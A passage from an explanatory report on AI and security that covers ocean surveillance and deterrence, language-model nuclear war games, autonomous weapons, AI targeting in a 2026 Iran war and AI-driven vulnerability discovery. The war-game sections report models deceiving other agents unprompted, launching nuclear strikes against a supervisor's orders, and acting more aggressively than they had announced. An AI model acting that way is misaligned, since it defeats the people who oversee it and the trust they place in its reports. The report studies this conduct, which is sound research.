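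Other researchers disagree. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that it might prove impossible to hide submarines from future sensors. Stupples, an electronic engineer in London, writes that AI is making the ocean transparent, and Asia Times reports that he thinks this could happen in the mid-2030s. In 2025 Chinese engineers described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, according to the South China Morning Post. Asia Times also cites two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, who note that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines it was hunting.

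Stefanick and Sanchez are more convincing because they start from physical limits. No algorithm can detect a sound that never reached the sensor. The main exception is a submarine followed from the moment it leaves port, because the hunter never has to search for it. American submarines followed Soviet ones this way during the Cold War, and Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said that the navy knew exactly where they were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China, but both countries have good reason to remember it.

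### When fear of being found is enough

Governments act on how vulnerable they believe their nuclear forces are, but they cannot inspect a rival's secret tracking software and have reasons to assume the worst. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the US Navy must follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol closely enough to sink it. He also admitted that the navy could not be highly certain of finding those submarines once a crisis had begun. A Chinese planner could easily take the goal more seriously than the admission.

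Exaggerated claims can have the same effect, because a rival that believes them may respond as if the system worked. The German broadcaster DW suggests that news of the Chinese study may be a form of psychological warfare, intended to make China look superior.

A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike might adopt launch on warning despite the danger of false alarms, or automate more of its launch system, as Horowitz's hypothesis about second-strike confidence predicts. It might instead disperse its launchers or send its submarines to sea. Dispersal makes the weapons harder to destroy, but it can alarm the rival and it takes weapons away from guarded bases.

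A state with more time can build more weapons. In the example above, going from 20 launchers to 100 cuts the chance of losing them all from 36% to 0.6%. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that better tracking could cause arms races for this reason. The rival may then see the larger arsenal as a new threat and invest more in tracking it.

Conventional war can produce the same fear by accident. American submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might also come close to Chinese missile submarines, and the Chinese government could not be sure which type they were hunting. A study that Stefanick quotes suggests that the United States might therefore have to give up some conventional advantages to limit the risk of nuclear use.

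### How surveillance can reassure

Better information can also prevent wars. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) argues that deterrence is more likely to fail when states misjudge each other. AI that helped them assess a rival's forces and intentions more accurately would make deterrence more effective, if the software was reliable and its data were not badly biased. She also describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine". Geist thinks this would preserve nuclear deterrence, because attackers could never be confident of finding every weapon. The same deception would make it harder for states to reassure their rivals.

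AI already helps monitor nuclear tests. The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses seismic and other stations around the world to detect explosions. In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) tested a machine-learning system that estimates where an event happened and which stations should have picked it up. It missed about 60% fewer events than the organisation's existing software, and it found some that human analysts had missed. Analysts there have since used it alongside the older system. Most of the events are earthquakes, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well the system would detect a small nuclear test. Better test detection offers reassurance without helping an attacker, because it doesn't reveal where a country keeps its missiles.

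Counting weapons in satellite images, as Morić and Korda propose for bombers, carries more risk, but it needs much less accuracy than an attack does. If software has a 95% chance of correctly identifying each of 60 bombers, it has only about a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. A few errors hardly matter for a treaty, because monitors would still detect a violation large enough to change the military balance. An attacker with the same error rate could leave three bombers intact. Monitors can also use images several days old, which are of little use for hitting a launcher that has moved.

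Surveillance can also show that a rival is not mobilising. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is preparing to attack. Its software detects real preparations 90% of the time, and wrongly reports preparations 5% of the time when there are none. If the software finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%. If the neighbour can hide its preparations half the time, the chance falls only to about 6%. Either result could persuade the government to keep its own forces at their bases. Signs of mobilisation are harder to interpret, because troops gathering at a border may be there for an exercise, a bluff or an invasion.

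Accurate pictures can also correct worst-case estimates. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. An American intelligence estimate of September 1961, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better information did not stop the arms race. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which showed Soviet leaders that their weakness was no longer a secret. Historians often cite the wish to repair that weakness as one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

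## Do AI advisers and autonomous weapons make crises escalate?

AI could escalate a crisis by giving leaders aggressive advice, or by acting before anyone can stop it. Researchers study the advice by having language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) play out simulated crises. In one set of games, models reached the nuclear level almost every time. But the results vary so much with the rules, goals and wording that they are poor forecasts of a real crisis. The evidence on autonomous weapons comes mostly from older automated systems, some of which failed faster than people could react. But losing a drone kills nobody, which gave at least one president a reason to hold back.

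### How a language model plays a war game

The researchers write a prompt that gives the model a role, such as the leader of a nuclear power, and describes the crisis. The prompt usually includes a menu of actions. The model outputs its choice and an explanation. A program then calculates the consequences, updates the description and prompts the model for its next move. Afterwards the researchers score each action by how far it escalated the conflict.

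Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first experiments of this kind. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the set-up. Eight AI agents each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. Some games began in peace, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated, often suddenly, and they tended to build up arms. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

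Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how language models and national security experts responded to a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 later models. In the tests, some models deceived others without being asked to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

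### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

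Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne ranked the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

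The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale, which Payne classes as tactical nuclear use (strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons). In 76%, at least one side reached 850, the level of threats against cities. The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 appearances, where a model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

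| Model | Tactical level (450) or higher | Threats against cities (850) or higher | All-out nuclear war (1,000) | Actions that matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It includes any game that reached 450 or higher, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

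Of the three moves that reached all-out nuclear war, only Gemini's was deliberate. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne's design and interpretation of this rule. The rule also confused some reporters. The game's software caused accidents at random, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, took them as cases where models chose to go further than their own reasoning supported. Accidents happened in 86% of games, a rate that chance alone can produce. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one.

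Payne's evidence of deception is more persuasive. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the scale, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In one turn, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the enemy's cities instead. Its opponents could see its record but did not adapt. Gemini was unreliable at every level, and sometimes wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful.

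GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won 75% of them. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, which an accident turned into all-out war.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at the tactical level or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

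### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for advice instead of having them play a leader. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 were about escalation and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses.

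In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up between 8% of responses for ERNIE and 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

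When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and five staff officers each ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. What reaches the leader may then depend on which officer writes the briefing.

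Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference could be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

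Consistent advice was not always restrained, and a model that showed restraint in a crisis did not necessarily support arms control. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of responses. But it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, and declined to cooperate in 69% of responses about arms control.

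### Why are the results so different?

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the benchmark's 2% is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include at least one. A low rate per decision can therefore produce frequent nuclear use over a long crisis. But 47% is only about half of 95%, so the design of the games probably explains much of the remaining gap.

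Payne's rules reward escalation, because the more aggressive side gains territory. They do not directly penalise deaths, although heavy fighting wears down both armies. A concession would usually have lost ground, so it is less surprising that no model made one. Some of the prompts also strongly encourage nuclear use. In one scenario, the model reads that an enemy attack may be hours away and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In another, it reads that defeat means the end of the regime and that it must consider all options.

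These prompts also make the effect of deadlines hard to interpret. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. GPT-5.2 may have escalated because time was short, because the stakes were higher, or because the prompt had practically instructed it to.

A small experiment supports the idea that goals matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their games differed from Payne's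 in more than one way.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training texts are partly to blame. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials often express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents would learn mainly the threats.

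The game's rules cannot be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. But a model that behaves safely in one test may behave dangerously in another. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, yet it reached the tactical nuclear level in all of Payne's deadline games.

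Wording can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeated the kind of game that Rivera and colleagues had used, adding two simple interventions that did not require retraining the models, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for armed forces that write their prompts carefully. But if a few sentences can reduce escalation, a hurried officer could undo the effect by leaving them out or writing different ones.

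### What would people have done?

To conclude that AI makes crises more dangerous, researchers need to know how people would behave in the same situation. Payne's games and the benchmark have no human comparison group. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many of them. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) makes a start by giving six models and groups of American students the same crises and menus of options, but students are a weaker guide than generals to what a president would do.

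War games with human players are also an imperfect guide to real crises, because nobody dies if a player makes a bad choice. League and Dawson note that such games also encourage players to take more action than real leaders would. Experts who seem calmer than a model in a game might be calmer still in a real crisis, or might panic. There has been no nuclear war between great powers to check the results against.

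Real fear may be an important restraint. Payne argues that it shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved during the Cuban missile crisis. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that AI models may not understand stakes as people perceive them. The games cannot show whether he is right, because a model that can tell it is in a game has no reason to treat the deaths as real. A good test would have to present a crisis that the model could not distinguish from a real one, without giving it access to anything dangerous.

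Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An adviser that did this in a new kind of crisis could give advice that sounded well informed but was badly wrong.

### From playing a leader to briefing one

Payne points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions. A more realistic worry is that a model summarises the intelligence, predicts the enemy's response or drafts the options that a leader sees.

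Leaders may reject an AI adviser's aggressive advice, as they already reject some of the options that military planners prepare. A president may also find it useful to see the case for a threat before deciding against it. Advice is most dangerous if it changes what the leader believes about the enemy. If a model wrongly reports that a rival is about to attack, even a cautious leader might order a strike that the model never recommended. Menu-based tests are good at measuring how a model chooses between options, but they provide little evidence about this kind of error.

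In Payne's games, the models often predicted their opponents' behaviour well but failed at the most important moments. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. An anxious leader might find overestimates easier to believe. Before one of GPT-5.2's most extreme moves, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide a real strike, but predicted only another threat.

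Erskine and Miller think that people will defer to language models partly because the models sound human. A leader may assume that fluent advice reflects careful judgement, when the software has only produced a likely sequence of words. This could strengthen automation bias and let leaders blame a machine for their own decisions. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how people use models, so the war games with only AI players cannot test it. Researchers would need to give the same crisis to leaders with and without an AI adviser, then compare what they do.

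Time pressure would make deference more likely. Zhao thinks military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. A leader with an hour can ask a second model, a human expert and an ally, and notice if their answers conflict. With five minutes, the leader may see only one answer, and cannot tell whether the model would have answered differently if asked again.

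### When machines react to machines

Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, because they could fight before anyone asks for advice. American and Chinese writers have both imagined battles that move too fast for human control. CNAS warns that an ordinary accident in such a battle could escalate before people have time to intervene.

Suppose two countries place autonomous weapons near a disputed border. Country A's weapons respond to each attack with *a* times as much force, and country B's respond with *b* times as much. Each round in which both sides respond once multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The fighting grows if that product is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1.

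If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.6, their product is 0.9, and after 15 rounds the force has fallen to about a fifth of its original level. If *b* is 0.8 instead, the product is 1.2, and the force grows to about 15 times its original level in the same 15 rounds, which take one minute at four seconds each. In both cases, Country B's weapons respond with less force than they receive, so B might reasonably consider them safe. But B cannot know whether the fighting will grow unless it also knows how A's weapons respond, and A will probably keep that secret.

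Real weapons run out of ammunition, and many would need a person's approval before each attack. But the example still shows why testing one side's weapons alone isn't enough, because two systems can each work as designed and together produce a battle that neither government wanted.

Rival autonomous forces have not fought a publicly documented battle of this kind. Friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot air defence system offer some indirect evidence. In Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the plane's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications its crew needed to follow what was happening in the wider airspace. The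 next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after the plane's equipment indicated that a hostile radar was tracking it, but nobody was hurt. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. At that scale, even a one-in-a-million error will probably kill someone. The Board also found that the system was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust it.

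The F-16 incident is the closest to the border example, because one side's radar prompted the other to fire. It ended quickly because both sides belonged to the same armed forces and could sort out the mistake, which two rivals in a crisis would find much harder. But people were still involved in these engagements, so the Patriot cases are better evidence about misplaced trust and lack of time than about fully autonomous weapons.

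There is more evidence from stock markets of how machines react to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% during the day, then recovered most of their losses within minutes. According to the American regulators' report, a large fund had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures (contracts whose value followed an index of share prices). The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold.

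An automatic rule then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Later research and a criminal case pointed to other contributing causes, so the fund's program may have played a smaller part. The crash still shows how programs that follow simple rules can amplify each other's activity, and how a short pause can help. In war, no exchange can impose a pause on both sides, and nobody can reverse a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades after the crash.

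CNAS identifies two further problems with autonomous weapons. The first is that they would follow their programmed rules even if those rules no longer made sense, whereas soldiers told to defend a disputed area without starting a war will usually understand what that means in a situation nobody planned for. The second is that they might be out of radio contact when leaders agree to a ceasefire. British and American troops had the same problem in January 1815, when they fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

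### Does losing a drone leave room for restraint?

Uncrewed weapons could also prevent escalation. If a rival shoots down a drone, no pilot is killed or captured, so leaders may feel less pressure to respond with force. An autonomous vehicle can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, because it has no crew to protect.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also told reporters that it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

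Trump's own explanation makes this a fairly strong case, although leaders do not always give their real reasons, and he may have wanted to avoid a war anyway. Restraint can be easier when no crew is killed, but leaders have also shown it after much worse losses. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 spy plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered a strike but did not order one.

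In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals similar crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. They escalated less when the aircraft was a drone, and a survey experiment supported the result. This is better evidence than a single real crisis, because Lin-Greenberg could change the type of aircraft while keeping the rest of the scenario much the same. But the players risked nothing, which is the usual weakness of war games. The drones also had remote pilots, so the study does not show how leaders would respond to a weapon that had chosen its own target.

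CNAS suggests that the same advantage might also encourage leaders to take more risks, if they believe fewer of their own people could die. If, for example, using drones halved the chance that each shoot-down leads to war but tripled the number of shoot-downs, the overall risk would rise by about 50%. Nobody has good enough figures to say whether this happens in practice. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

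The argument that drones encourage restraint also applies only to the country that loses the drone. If an autonomous boat sinks a ship and kills its sailors, their government has as much reason to retaliate as if a human crew had fired. The argument is therefore strongest for uncrewed systems used only for surveillance, because a rival can destroy one without killing anybody and a malfunction is unlikely to kill anybody either.

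### AI advice in recent wars

The 2026 war in Iran is the best-documented case of AI decision support in a large war. The Maven Smart System, which American forces used to choose targets, included Anthropic's language model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and analysed the results of strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that Maven recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

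People still made the decision to fire, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, but it is less clear how carefully they could check each recommendation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck after one month, more than 400 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

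The deadliest known mistake for civilians was a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed more than 165 people, most of them young girls. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian news report from Money.bg, says that the Pentagon's preliminary findings attributed the strike to outdated coordinates from an American intelligence agency. The school had been separate from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. If this second-hand account of an unfinished investigation is right, the original error was in the data, and it is unclear whether a slower process would have caught it.

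Nothing in these accounts links any escalation of the war to advice from Maven or Claude. President Trump and the Israeli government decided to start it, and the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day was an obvious escalation whatever software helped to plan it. But AI may have influenced the scale of the war. A shortage of researched targets used to slow bombing campaigns, and Maven largely removed that shortage. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, the software could have made a wider war more tempting, without ever recommending it, by making a quick win look likely.

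There is less public information about the wars of 2025. SIPRI's account of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 describes AI that guided missiles, not AI that advised commanders. Israel used software to recommend targets in Gaza, and Erskine and Miller note that it became notorious. They also describe reported tests of AI that predicts an enemy's attacks, a use that would bring AI closer to decisions about whether to go to war. According to Zhao, major powers already use AI in war games, but it is uncertain how much they use it in actual military decisions.

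The lack of a proven case of AI advice escalating a crisis is only weak evidence that such advice is safe. To prove one, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the commanders saw and what they would have done without the advice. Governments rarely publish the first two, and the third is hard to establish even with full access to the records.

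## Does AI that finds software flaws help defenders or attackers?

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people fix them, and many organisations take months to install available fixes. Defenders will probably gain in the long run, because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release a program. Until then, hospitals, utilities and others that run old or rarely updated equipment will probably become easier to attack.

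### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an intruder can use. It usually starts as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for decades. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) mentions a 27-year-old vulnerability that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Someone who wants a flaw fixed reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code. They check the report, write a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) and publish it. Each organisation that uses the program must then install the patch on its machines, and any machine without it remains vulnerable.

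An attacker who finds the same flaw keeps quiet and writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Criminals do this, and so do intelligence agencies, which can use the same AI models. An attacker who has not found the flaw can wait for the patch, because the change to the program often shows where the flaw was. Publishing a patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but puts everyone else in more danger.

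AI has made it cheap to exploit flaws that are already public. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), researchers normally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. This long-standing custom gives users time to update, but it protects them less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch on the day it is released.

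Defenders can use AI to search code for flaws, check whether a reported flaw is real, and write and test a patch. AI helps them less with installing the patch, because someone still has to find every affected machine, make sure the patch does not break anything, and often switch the machine off for a while.

A recent flaw in Linux, which runs on many of the world's servers, shows how these steps can overlap. A researcher at Anthropic reported the flaw, and the company's Claude model wrote a working exploit to demonstrate it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the patch changed only four lines, and Linux developers published it in mid-October 2026. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still working on fixes for their own users. For about two weeks, attackers could study the patch while many users had no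 finished update to install. Users who knew about the problem could protect themselves by turning off the affected feature. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers on which the feature was reachable from the internet, and noticed that someone already seemed to be scanning for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass break-ins by early November.

### How the balance changes as AI improves

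Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance depends on how much both sides invest, even if they always invest equally. In their model, a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds a share *f* of them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed, which number 1,000 × *f* × (1 − *f*). If each side finds 10%, the attacker finds 100, but the defender has found 10 of those, which leaves 90. If each side finds 50%, the attacker has 250 usable flaws. If each side finds 90%, the attacker finds 900, but the defender has found 810 of those, which leaves 90. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker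 until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

The model counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. If only 60% of systems install each patch, the average system is still open to 40% of the flaws that both sides found, so the number of usable flaws becomes 1,000 × *f* × (1 − 0.6*f*). If each patch also reveals its flaw, attackers can use it on the unpatched 40% of systems even if they had not found it themselves. The table shows how many flaws an attacker could use against the average system in each case.

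| Share of flaws each side finds | Every system installs each patch | 60% of systems install each patch | 60% install, and each patch reveals its flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 94 | 130 |
| 50% | 250 | 350 | 450 |
| 90% | 90 | 414 | 450 |
| 99% | 10 | 402 | 406 |

Slow patch installation matters little when both sides find few flaws. If each side finds 10% of flaws, raising the share of systems that install each patch from 60% to 100% lowers the number of usable flaws only from 94 to 90. If each side finds 90%, the same change lowers the number from 414 to 90. Raising discovery from 90% to 99% while installation stays at 60% lowers it only from 414 to 402. If half the systems or fewer install each patch, every improvement in both sides' discovery helps the attacker.

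These figures assume that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender. Before modern AI, the overlap could be small. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model in which attackers and defenders shared 9% of their finds in new software and 0.8% in mature software. AI may be increasing the overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports a complaint by Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, that researchers using the same AI tools were flooding the project with reports of the same flaws. But overlap helps defenders only if people install the patches. If both sides find the same 100 flaws and 60% of systems install each patch, the average system still has 40 of them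 unpatched.

Counting flaws can also make defence look easier than it is, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has 10 flaws, each side finds 90% of them and everyone installs every patch, there is a 9% chance for each flaw that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. The attacker then has a 61% chance of having at least one usable flaw. To bring that below 10%, each side would have to find about 99% of the flaws.

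### What AI has found and what people have fixed

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested whether AI could both find and repair flaws in software. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Systems in the semi-final a year earlier found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the teams provided 11 patches for such flaws.

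The contest was easier than ordinary repair work in some ways, because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and no team had to persuade a volunteer to accept its patch or a hospital to install it. DARPA then offered prizes for work on software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 software packages by the time that programme ended in March 2026.

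Project Glasswing is much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and other organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar AI model. The mathematical model above shows why a head start could help. If defenders find 50% of 1,000 flaws while attackers find 10%, and everyone installs the patches, attackers have 50 usable flaws instead of 90. But if attackers later find 50% too, they have 250, unless defenders by then find more than 50%.

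In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs have been slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and unpaid volunteers often maintain. According to Anthropic's running count (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some of them unchecked, and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. In mid-2026, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to the Atlantic Council. The share of reported flaws with a patch has since doubled, but the number without one has tripled,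 from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Anthropic says the share was so low early on partly because many reports were still within the 90-day window and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But some maintainers also asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Critics doubt both the numbers and their value. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found something "fishy" in the early data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later analysed the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger and counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 marked as fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Daniel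 Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he analysed, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

Stenberg's results look much worse than the 94% that outside firms confirmed. One possible reason is that Anthropic now sends many reports directly to maintainers without an outside check first, including 3,225 of the 5,087 it had reported by November. This saves the company's reviewers time but moves the work to the maintainers. Garrity's count of fixes is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger since September, leaving maintainers little time to deal with them. On either count, though, maintainers have fixed at most about an eighth of what Anthropic has reported.

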